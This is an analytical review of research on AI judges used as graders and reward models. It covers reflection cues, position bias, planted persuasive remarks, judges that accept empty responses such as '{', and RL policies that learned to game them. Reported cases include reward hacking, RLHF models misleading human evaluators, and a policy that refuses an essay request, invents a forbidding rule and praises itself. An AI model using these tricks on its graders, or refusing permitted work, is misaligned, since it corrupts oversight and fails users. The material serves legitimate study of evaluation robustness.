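Reflection phrases, which sound like reconsideration, can influence a judge choosing between two complete answers. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected this after noticing that some judges favoured whichever answer came last. On Emerton-DPO, a set of answer pairs with known human preferences, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer 60% of the time when it came first and 85% of the time when it came second. The researchers proposed that a model trained on long reasoning treats earlier text as intermediate reasoning and later text as the conclusion. If so, reflection phrases should strengthen the preference for the later answer.

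To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. They report that the phrase pushed DeepSeek judges further towards the second answer, and call the effect *superficial reflection bias*. They show the results only in a chart for the DeepSeek family, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or whether it extends to other developers' models.

Reasoning training alone cannot explain the effect, because DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, showed it too. V3's preference for the last answer was even stronger than R1's. V3 was correct 39% of the time when the better answer came first and 93% when it came second. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data that the DeepSeek models share.

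Another of their comparisons suggests that training on data from reasoning models may pass on the preference for the second answer. On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first answer, scoring 90% when the better answer came first and 65% when it came second. DeepSeek's R1-70B, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.3 70B, scored 61% and 72%, favouring the second. On another dataset, Orca-DPO, both models did slightly better when the better answer came first.

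In the same paper, the researchers tested three remedies: a system prompt that warned against specific biases, a general instruction to reflect on possible bias, and five worked examples of unbiased judging. The largest average gains, of 19, 16 and 27 percentage points respectively, came in tests where the prompt included a claim that most people or an expert favoured a wrong answer. The researchers did not test the remedies against reflection phrases. Against position bias, the most similar bias they did test, no remedy raised average accuracy by more than 4 points, and the worked examples lowered it slightly in every comparison.

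### A larger test of reasoning and non-reasoning judges

Much the same team then built THEATER, a benchmark for what they call *fake reasoning bias*. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), ten reasoning models and seven ordinary ones chose between two answers to each question, with 100 questions from each of eight sets. Four sets contain human preferences between responses, and four contain factual questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology.

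In half of the tests, the researchers inserted a short cue between the answers: a repeated "wait", "Let me think." or a phrase announcing second thoughts. The wrong answer always came second, so a judge would lose accuracy if the cue pushed it towards that answer. They also measured the *robustness rate*, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the change. The table averages their results over the three cues and the four sets of each type.

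| Judges and questions | Accuracy without a cue | Accuracy with a cue | Verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, preferences | 73.8% | 66.4% | 80% |
| Reasoning, preferences | 68.8% | 63.7% | 75% |
| Ordinary, factual | 86.0% | 82.5% | 88% |
| Reasoning, factual | 81.5% | 78.9% | 84% |

The paper concludes that ordinary models are generally more robust and describes a paradox of "more thinking, less robust". This conclusion is based on the last column, but the accuracy figures suggest the opposite, because the cues lowered the ordinary judges' accuracy more than the reasoning judges' on seven of the eight sets.

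The two measures can give conflicting results because a verdict can change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Verdicts can also change by chance, since the models chose their words with some randomness, and the robustness rate counts every such change as if the cue had caused it. A long chain of thought may make chance changes more likely, and several of the reasoning models were small and often close to guessing. One with 7 billion parameters scored 53% on history questions before the researchers changed anything. To separate the cue's effect from chance, the researchers would have needed to run the original prompt twice and measure how often the verdict changed.

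Small differences between the groups deserve little weight in any case. The paper reports the reasoning judges' average accuracy with the second-thoughts cue on Truthy-DPO, one of the preference sets, as 58% in one place and 69% in another. This gap is larger than most of the effects in the table above.

### Fabricated arguments for the wrong answer

In the other half of the THEATER tests, the judges read the two answers followed by a short argument for the wrong one. Claude 3.5 wrote these arguments in three styles. Shallow arguments appealed to experts or common knowledge, deep ones gave several steps of analysis, and fake reflections first favoured the right answer and then switched to the wrong one. These arguments come closer to a persuasive wrong derivation, but they appeared outside both answers, so a judge might have taken them for guidance from whoever wrote the prompt.

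The arguments lowered scores much more than the cues did, at least in chemistry. Without the arguments, both groups of judges had scored a little under 80%. With them, the ordinary judges averaged 39% to 43%, depending on the style, and the reasoning judges 55% to 59%. On Truthy-DPO, where both groups had scored about 65%, the shallow argument lowered the ordinary judges' score to 49% and the reasoning judges' to 44%. Wang and colleagues describe a divide in which reasoning models resist better than ordinary ones on factual questions and worse on subjective ones.

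Comparing models from the same developer gives a less orderly picture. The table shows accuracy after a fake reflection.

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Chemistry, ordinary | Chemistry, reasoning | Truthy-DPO, ordinary | Truthy-DPO, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 84% | 52% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 21% | 22% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 74% | 55% | 68% | 50% |
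| GPT-5 chat and GPT-5 | 76% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

In chemistry, DeepSeek's reasoning model resisted far better than its ordinary one, but both of OpenAI's reasoning models did worse than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning group's advantage in chemistry therefore depends largely on which models are in it. The newest judge in any of these experiments on openers, reflection phrases and persuasive wording is GPT-5, released in August 2025, so they don't show how models from 2026 would do.

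#### What the judges wrote

The researchers read chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to see how the models came to accept the arguments. In one case, the user asked for the best restaurant nearby. One answer asked for the user's location so it could help, and the other explained that an AI has no location. R1 at first favoured the second answer for its accuracy. When the prompt added that many experts preferred the first, R1 wrote that it still needed to reason it through. It then judged the first answer more helpful, chose it, and explained that experts probably preferred it for the same reason.

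One would expect this from a judge that reasons towards a conclusion it has already been given, and its chain of thought would look sound to anyone checking it. But a single pair of runs can't establish that the remark about experts caused the change, and it's debatable which answer is better.

Wang and colleagues also claim that short cues inflate a judge's confidence. In their example, QwQ-32B expressed uncertainty four times without the cue and once with it. According to the paper, the cue also led the judge to the wrong answer. In the printed transcripts, however, QwQ-32B chooses the correct statement about proteins both times, and its letter changes only because the two options had swapped places.

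#### Warnings and self-reflection

Two prompts were meant to protect the judges. One warned them against premature conclusions and elaborate but empty reasoning, and the other told them to check whether superficial features were influencing them. In chemistry, the prompts raised the reasoning judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 points when the researchers had inserted a short cue. The judges then scored 84% to 87%, well above the 76% they had scored with neither cue nor prompt, so resistance to the cue can't explain the whole gain. Either the prompts made the judges better at chemistry in general, or the runs differed for some other reason.

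The warning raised the judges' scores on the fabricated chemistry arguments by 4 to 9 points, but the ordinary judges still scored only about 50% and the reasoning judges a little over 60%.

The paper's most worrying result on Truthy-DPO is that self-reflection lowered the reasoning judges' accuracy by 8 points when the cue expressed second thoughts. The entire loss came from o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%, while the average of the other nine stayed at about 65%. The wrong answer always came second in these tests, so a judge that always chose the first would score 100%. o1-mini may have switched from nearly always choosing the first answer to usually choosing the second, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about its reasoning.

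### Persuasive remarks in wrong solutions

A response can also contain remarks aimed directly at the judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added such remarks to wrong solutions to mathematics problems without changing the mathematics. GPT-4o wrote the solutions, with deliberate mistakes in calculation, logic or notation, for up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks, and human annotators reviewed them. Fourteen AI judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the remarks.

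The remarks used seven techniques. "Consistency" remarks said that the method matched reasoning the judge had approved before, and "identity" remarks said that a model that values logic would naturally agree with the solution. "Authority" remarks cited an expert's approval, and "majority" remarks claimed that about 93% of people agreed. The other three techniques were flattery, pity for the solver's hardships, and "reciprocity", a request to reward the solver's effort.

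For four of the judges, the paper reports results for every technique on every benchmark, giving 24 comparisons per technique. Reciprocity raised the average score in 23 of them and consistency in 22, but pity in only seven. Appeals to consistency produced the largest single increase, raising GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark by 8.0%, from 3.88 to 4.19. Across all 24 comparisons, they raised scores by about 3% on average.

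GPT-4o was vulnerable to only some of the techniques, although Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable. The scores it gave rose in 14 of 42 comparisons, mostly in response to the consistency and reciprocity techniques, and fell in the other 28. Over all 42, they fell by 0.7% on average. The claim that most people agreed lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, perhaps because such a remark is out of place in a mathematics solution and the judge treated it as a warning sign.

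Combining techniques had a larger effect. Consistency and identity together raised scores from Qwen2.5-14B by 5.8% to 10.6%, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for consistency alone. Larger models were not consistently harder to persuade. For example, scores from Llama 3.1 70B rose in more comparisons than scores from the 8B version.

Persuasion also worked when Qwen2.5-14B compared two solutions to the same problem and only one contained the remarks. That solution's win rate rose from 36% to 42% when the remarks appealed to consistency. The other solution's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. The remarks seem to have mattered mainly when the judge would otherwise have called a tie.

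These effects are small compared with the scores the wrong solutions received without any persuasion. On GSM8K, they averaged 4.40 out of 5 from GPT-3.5 and 3.29 from GPT-4o. Some partial credit may be fair for a solution with a single mistake, but such high starting scores matter more than a rise of a tenth of a point. The experiment also had no threshold for acceptance and no correct solutions, so it can't measure the false-positive rate or how well the judges distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. If the same remarks raised the scores of correct solutions equally, the judge would be more generous but no worse at telling right from wrong.

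None of the judges that Hwang and colleagues name is a reasoning model. They tried chain-of-thought prompting with Qwen2.5-14B on the MATH problems and report that it tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge often included the persuasive language in its justification. An instruction to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of consistency and pity, but not of identity or reciprocity. These results come from one judge and one benchmark, where no single technique had raised the average score by more than 2% to begin with.

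## What policies learn from a judge that scores how right an answer looks

A judge that is right 19 times out of 20 can still be dangerous as a reward, because training can teach the policy to regularly write the kind of response that the judge wrongly accepts. This can happen only if the policy writes such a response during training and the judge accepts it, so errors on responses the policy never writes have no effect.

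The judge must also accept the bad response more often than it accepts the policy's usual ones. Suppose a policy solves 40% of its problems, and the judge grades its real attempts correctly but accepts the bare word "Solution" 90% of the time. If the policy writes "Solution" once in 100 responses, that response usually earns 1, while the average is about 0.4. GRPO then makes "Solution" more probable, so the policy writes it more often and earns more rewards for it, which raises its probability further. If the policy had solved 95% of its problems, "Solution" would have scored below average, and training would have made it less probable.

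### A policy that stopped answering

Something like this happened in the training run that led Zhao and colleagues to test openers. The policy stopped solving questions and wrote little except openers, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding it. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and it drifted much further from its starting point than in a normal run.

This judge accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to at least two-thirds of the questions in each of the later tests, so a policy that solves fewer than that can get more reward by giving this opener instead of trying to solve the questions. The reward alone would not have revealed the collapse, because it looks the same whether the judge is rewarding solutions or openers.

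### Wrong answers that persuade people

Well-argued wrong answers are harder to notice than one-word responses, which look wrong to anyone who reads a few. An influential early experiment on such answers used people as the final graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgments. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program.

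Training barely improved correctness, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the responses. Where the models were wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false-positive rate rose. On the reading questions, it went from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, it went from 30% to 48%. After training, the invented evidence for wrong answers was more convincing, and the arguments for them were more consistent. Before training, an argument sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other.

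Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found that the published code cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the policy usually could not have known the answer. The reward models did not see the texts at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with the full texts, chain-of-thought prompting and a model that could read the texts, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments. Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the text imitates real evaluators, who have no time to check a long document.

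The criticism makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, but also a clear example of a policy learning to make its answers look right. A reward model that is never given the text cannot check whether an answer is true, so it can only reward arguments that sound like the ones people accept.

### Self-play with a hidden check

Zhou measured what a policy learns from an AI judge by having one model, Qwen3-4B, play both parts in a training loop:

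1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions.
2. The same model, acting as judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. For each question, a program pairs an answer that the judge accepted with one that it rejected.
4. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the accepted answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

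The loop ran twice, and Zhou repeated the experiment with three random seeds. A separate program then checked whether the policy's final answers to 1,319 test questions matched the known answers. The results were not shown to the policy or the judge or used in training, so the policy could not have learned to satisfy the check.

The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds on a smaller sample, the judge kept accepting near 90% of answers and accuracy still hardly changed.

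Accuracy was low because the policy had to answer in a short, fixed format without reasoning first. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can work through them. Zhou imposed the restriction so that the policy would produce many wrong answers that it could make persuasive.

### Why the gap has a ceiling

A judge's pass rate combines the right answers it accepts and the wrong ones it accepts:

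pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, so

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.

About 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong (0.515/0.716). If the training questions were similar, most of the answers DPO promoted were wrong too.

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

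gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate).

The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate is at most 1 and the last term only reduces the gap. This bound follows from the definitions, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Zhou calculates it from the accuracy before training, so the gap in an experiment could exceed it only if accuracy fell. The experiments are informative because they show how close the gap came to the bound.

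| Policy and questions | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B on GSM-Plus, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

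The gap can be small even when the judge often accepts wrong answers. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the policy gave few of them.

### The answers changed, not the judge

Since the same model writes and grades the answers, training could have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more persuasive. Zhou ruled this out by using the original, untrained judge to grade answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B model and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model. The wrong answers it accepted from the trained model were shorter on average than those from before training, and they were neatly structured but had arithmetic errors.

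A control experiment changed only the reward. When the policy was rewarded for matching the known answer, its accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and actual accuracy moved by less than 1 point. Using the judge's verdict as the reward raised the pass rate by 14 points but left accuracy flat. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflated pass rate. Even a perfect reward taught the policy little here, however, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much real learning a flawed judge prevents.

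### Other judges make the same mistakes

A policy might exploit quirks of its own judge that other judges don't share. To test this, Zhou had other models grade the same policy's answers without further training. The table shows the training run with the smallest effect of the three.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
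|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 36 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 31 points | 9 points |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers, including judges from other developers and one that was over three times the policy's size. The effect was weakest on Llama, whose false-positive rate rose by 9 points. More than half of Llama's loss in discrimination came from rejecting right answers that it would previously have accepted.

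The last row shows a panel that accepts an answer only if all three judges do. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, the panel would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training (0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764). It accepted 44%, so the judges already tended to make the same mistakes. After training, it accepted 55%, not far above the 47% expected from unrelated mistakes. By then, the panel was failing mainly because each judge accepted most wrong answers.

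Using the panel as the reward did not help either. Over three training runs, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before this training and 85% after it.

Zhou also offers a proof that voting cannot solve the problem when all the judges share one sense of plausibility and are more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is. Under any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never hurts an answer, the panel is then more likely to accept plausible answers too. If every judge is nearly certain to accept a highly plausible wrong answer, so is the panel. The proof does not apply to a panel with a member that works out the answer for itself.

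### Selection without training

A judge can inflate its own results even when nobody trains the policy. In Zhou's programming test, a judge picked the program it rated best, a method called *best-of-N selection*. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the share it accepted exceeded the share that worked by 20 points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

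The more programs the judge grades, the more chances it has to accept a wrong one. In a related test, the same judge accepted 44.5% of wrong programs. If its verdicts on 16 wrong programs were independent, the chance that it would reject them all would be 0.555¹⁶, or less than 1 in 10,000. The real chance is higher because programs for the same problem tend to resemble each other, but a judge that grades enough wrong programs will usually accept at least one.

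A stricter prompt is not a reliable fix. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 72 points with a lenient instruction, but with a strict one it accepted so few of the same programs that the gap was −11 points.

### Runs that went wrong and runs that did not

Zhou repeated the GSM8K loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, and its false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly, to 60% and 64%. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. Since only the seed varied, the difference must come from chance, such as which answers the policy happened to write early on.

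The three inflated runs also produced longer responses, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the Qwen runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter. A developer watching only for longer responses, or only for shorter ones, would have missed one of these cases.

### Rewarding a match with a blind solution

As a remedy, Zhou rewarded responses only if they matched the solution the judge produced without seeing them. Across three training runs with Qwen3-4B, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The ordinary judge's false-positive rate had risen from 65% to 89% on the same questions.

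Zhou also trained the Gemma policy this way, using Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. In all three runs, the pass rate stayed within one answer of the true accuracy, and the false-positive rate was about 0.5%. Two of the five ordinary Gemma runs also showed no inflation, so three good runs could partly be luck. The very low false-positive rate is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how many runs went wrong.

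Zhou notes that the protection would be weaker if the policy and the judge tended to make the same errors. Under the new reward, the policies' accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat. In the one Gemma run that Zhou checked on all the test questions, it fell from 19.4% to 17.7%.

The conditions in Zhou's main experiments favoured reward hacking. When the policies could reason before answering, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The loop also had a weaker effect when Llama-3.1-8B was both policy and judge, perhaps because that judge originally accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers. Most of the training used grade-school mathematics, and the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens. The results therefore don't show what a policy would learn from a judge that reasons at length.

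### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

Whether the Gemma policy exploited its judge at all seems to have depended on chance. But when a judge has several known loopholes, it may be possible to predict which one a policy will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by measuring the policy and the judge separately before training.

They studied 14 kinds of empty response to mathematics problems, including a lone "{", "Thought process:", fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. The judges had a reference answer for each problem. For each kind, the researchers submitted one fixed text, or random characters in the case of gibberish, as the answer to 471 problems and recorded how often the judge accepted it. They also sampled 4,000 responses from the policy to find out how often it wrote responses of that kind. Training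 used 256 responses per step, so they defined the *exposure* of a loophole as

exposure = 256 × share of responses that use it × judge's false-positive rate for it.

Exposure is the number of rewards that the policy is expected to collect from a loophole in each step at the start of training. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's responses claimed that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. The exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. Another 0.59% of responses claimed that a theorem proved the answer correct. The judge accepted this claim 90% of the time, but its exposure was lower, at about 1.4, because the policy made it less often. The difference in exposure correctly predicted that the policy would exploit the first claim before the second.

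The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never wrote such responses on its own (19 of 174,760 samples), so Lyu and colleagues planted the loopholes by fine-tuning it on examples that contained them. In the main experiment, they set each kind of loophole at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, independently of what the judges accepted. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps and counted a loophole as exploited once the share of evaluation responses that used it successfully had risen by at least 5 points in two consecutive evaluations.

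| Training runs | Runs with exploitation | First loophole predicted by exposure | First loophole predicted by false-positive rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four main judges | 7 of 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Three held-out judges | 5 of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| One loophole blocked by a rule | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Only two loopholes planted | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 |

The held-out judges are the best test of whether the rule works beyond the cases used to develop it. Exposure correctly predicted which loophole the policy would exploit in all five runs with exploitation. With the main judges, no loophole with an exposure below 1.92 had taken hold. Using that value as a threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine held-out runs. One held-out judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" as the answer to 85% of the problems when its built-in reasoning was off.

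The rule predicts only which loophole comes first. In several runs, a loophole that the judge accepted more often took over later. Once most responses use the first loophole, the average reward is high, so only responses that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common.

#### Why hard problems are more dangerous

Every case of exploitation occurred on problems that the policy usually failed. On easier problems, which it solved about 76% of the time, the policy exploited nothing. GRPO offers an explanation, because it scales each reward by how unusual success is within a group of eight responses to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted response receives an advantage of

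√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*).

The advantage is about 1.9 when *q* is 20%, which is typical of the hard problems early in training, and about 0.7 when *q* is 64%, which is typical of the easy ones. The same empty response therefore has more than twice the effect on a hard problem, where it may be the only response in its group to earn any reward. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

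In Zhou's experiments, too, a policy that usually failed was the most exposed, and the exposure rule helps to explain why nobody had to plant anything. Before training, 79% of the answers were wrong and the judge accepted 65% of those, so about half of all answers were accepted mistakes. That is about 130 in every 256 answers, compared with a threshold of about 2 for the empty responses. The comparison is rough, because wrong answers are not a single pattern that a policy can repeat and Zhou used a different training method. Lyu and colleagues could also list their 14 kinds of empty response in advance, whereas a developer cannot list every persuasive mistake. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small policy, on problems with whole-number answers.

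#### Accurate judges that failed in training

A judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary responses was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a model fine-tuned to check answers, was 97.9% accurate on those responses, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted "{" as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

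Both of these judges could write up to 2,048 tokens before giving a verdict. The policy never exploited xVerify-0.5B, a smaller model built for checking answers, which could write only 16 tokens. It accepted each empty response on at most 0.4% of problems. Space to reason was therefore not enough to protect the larger judges, and a judge can resist empty responses without it. Because the judges also differ in training, size and prompt, the comparison does not show that reasoning made the larger ones worse.

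## What policies learn from a judge that reasons at length

Zhou's policies learned to fool a judge that could write at most 256 tokens. Liu and colleagues let their judges write up to 4,096 and trained policies against them for as many as 1,200 steps. According to a much stronger judge, the policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving, while those trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got worse. But when the researchers read the output of one of the best-scoring policies, they found it refusing users' requests and then praising its own refusals.

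### A stronger judge in place of the truth

The policies answered everyday chatbot requests, such as writing an essay or giving advice, which have no known answer to check against. Liu and colleagues therefore used a *gold-standard judge*, a stronger model whose verdicts they treated as the truth. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, partly because its chain of thought is available to copy.

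Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to judge from about 164,000 examples that the gold-standard judge had scored from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores, while the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's chain of thought. Reinforcement learning then mainly taught the reasoning judges to finish properly. The share of their outputs that were malformed, for example because they never stopped, fell from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

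To compare the judges with the gold-standard judge, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical scores, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so giving a 4 instead of a 7 counts nine times as much as giving a 6. The paper multiplies alpha by 100, so perfect agreement is 100 and chance is 0. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B's agreement rose from 42 to 88 with training. The trained reasoning judges scored 86 with 4 billion parameters and 89 with 8 billion. On this test, a developer would have seen little reason to choose a reasoning judge.

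The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on requests that the judges had not seen in training. The reward was the judge's expected score, so if a judge put 60% probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the policy received 7.4. The gold-standard judge influenced these rewards only through the judges that had learned from it. It also graded the policies' responses to 1,000 separate test requests, but the researchers did not use those grades in training.

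### Rewards rose, but gold-standard scores diverged

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward of 9. Their gold-standard scores peaked and then fell with judges of every size, though with larger judges the peak was higher and the fall came later. The researchers also penalised the Llama policy, at four strengths, for drifting from its original behaviour, but it still exploited the largest non-reasoning judge.

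*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The judges saw a GSM8K problem and a solution but no reference answer, and replied only "Yes" or "No". They accepted more and more answers, but average accuracy on test problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but even Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47% with one policy and from 22% to 54% with another.

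Policies trained on Liu and colleagues' 4B and 8B reasoning judges again came close to the maximum reward, but this time their gold-standard scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, gold-standard scores still fell after peaking, though they peaked higher and fell less than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

Liu and colleagues interpret the late surge as a sign that the policies had explored long enough to discover an effective strategy. Lyu and colleagues' experiments with empty responses suggest a possible reason for the delay. Doubling a loophole's exposure roughly halved the time before the policy exploited it, and the policy had collected 234 to 804 rewards from each loophole before exploitation set in. A strategy that combines several unusual elements would rarely appear by chance, so a policy could need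 hundreds of steps to collect that many rewards from it. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often their policies wrote such responses early on, so this explanation is untested.

### What the high-scoring policy wrote

In the paper's main example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, refuses, claiming that the platform forbids it to write essays or any other text. It offers to help with something else, then makes it look as though the response has ended. The text that follows reads like someone else's assessment. It calls the refusal correct, quotes an invented rule that forbids exactly what the user asked for, and repeats both points at length.

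The response contains no advice about habits, but the gold-standard judge gave it 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of this policy's responses by hand and found the same strategy throughout. They did not publish comparable examples from the two Qwen policies, so it is less clear how those earned their high scores.

The researchers had seen policies write manipulative responses in earlier trials, so the grading prompt they used already marked where each response began and ended, and it included an instruction to treat any attempt to manipulate the score as a sign of very poor quality. After discovering the refusals, they reformatted and reworded the prompt and added rules aimed at this strategy, but the gold-standard judge still failed to detect it.

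### How a judge reasons from the invented rule

The paper includes the gold-standard judge's chain of thought for the essay request, which begins by correctly restating what the user wanted. The judge then states that "the policy" (here, the platform's rules) disallows a 350-word essay, although this rule appears only in the response it is grading. From this it concludes that the refusal is correct, repeating almost word for word the response's claim to have given a clear reason and offered alternatives.

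The judge also considers one of its real instructions, that a response should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. A refusal plainly fails this test, but the judge reasons that the essay is forbidden, so refusing must be correct. It then states that the response contains no adversarial content and gives it a 9.

This is Step Tracing from a false premise, as in the jacket example. If the platform had forbidden essays, the refusal would have been right, so the later steps follow well enough. But this premise was much easier to check than the wrong album in the Green Day example. The judge only had to notice that the rule came from the response and not from the judge's own instructions, which required no outside knowledge.

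In the second published transcript, GPT-4.1 compares two responses to a request for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. Another Llama policy wrote one of them. After its script, this policy restated the user's request with several invented formatting requirements, then gave a version of its answer that met them all. GPT-4.1 had instructions to write its own answer before judging either response, a form of commit-first judging, but the answer it wrote reproduced the policy's script and followed the invented format. GPT-4.1 then criticised the competing response for ignoring requirements the user had never set, and judged the policy's response significantly better.

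GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake in 2023, when it copied a response's miscount after being told to solve the problem independently. Here the judge may also have copied a bug, because the script calls a screenshot function that its video library does not appear to have. Writing its own answer before grading did not prevent the copying, because the judge had already read the response.

Both transcripts fit the idea that a judge can adopt a response's claims as premises and reason from them to a high score. But they are two selected examples, and neither comes from a judge that supplied the rewards. The trained Qwen3 judges had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, so they may well have reasoned similarly, but the paper contains none of their chains of thought. The transcripts also can't show which part of each response led to the high score. To find out, one could remove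 the invented rule or the self-praise from the same responses and have the judge score them again.

### The same strategies on a public benchmark

Liu and colleagues also tested the policies on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative writing requests and o3-mini for 500 hard prompts, such as programming and mathematics questions. The score is roughly the share of comparisons a model wins, adjusted for style, so the baseline scores 50%.

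One of the two Llama policies in the table trained with the 4B judge that scores single responses. The other trained with a *pairwise* 8B reasoning judge, which compares two responses at a time. Under this judge, each response's reward was the share of the other responses to the same request that it beat.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
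| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the single-response judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

An 8-billion-parameter model therefore appeared to match o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of early 2025. Without the adjustment for style, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model. It had learned to invent requirements, praise itself and repeatedly claim that the text was over.

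The policy trained with the single-response judge did much worse on hard prompts than on creative writing requests. GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer first only on the hard prompts, but that step may not explain the gap. The two parts also differ in their tasks and baselines, and the other policy scored 86.2% under the same instructions.

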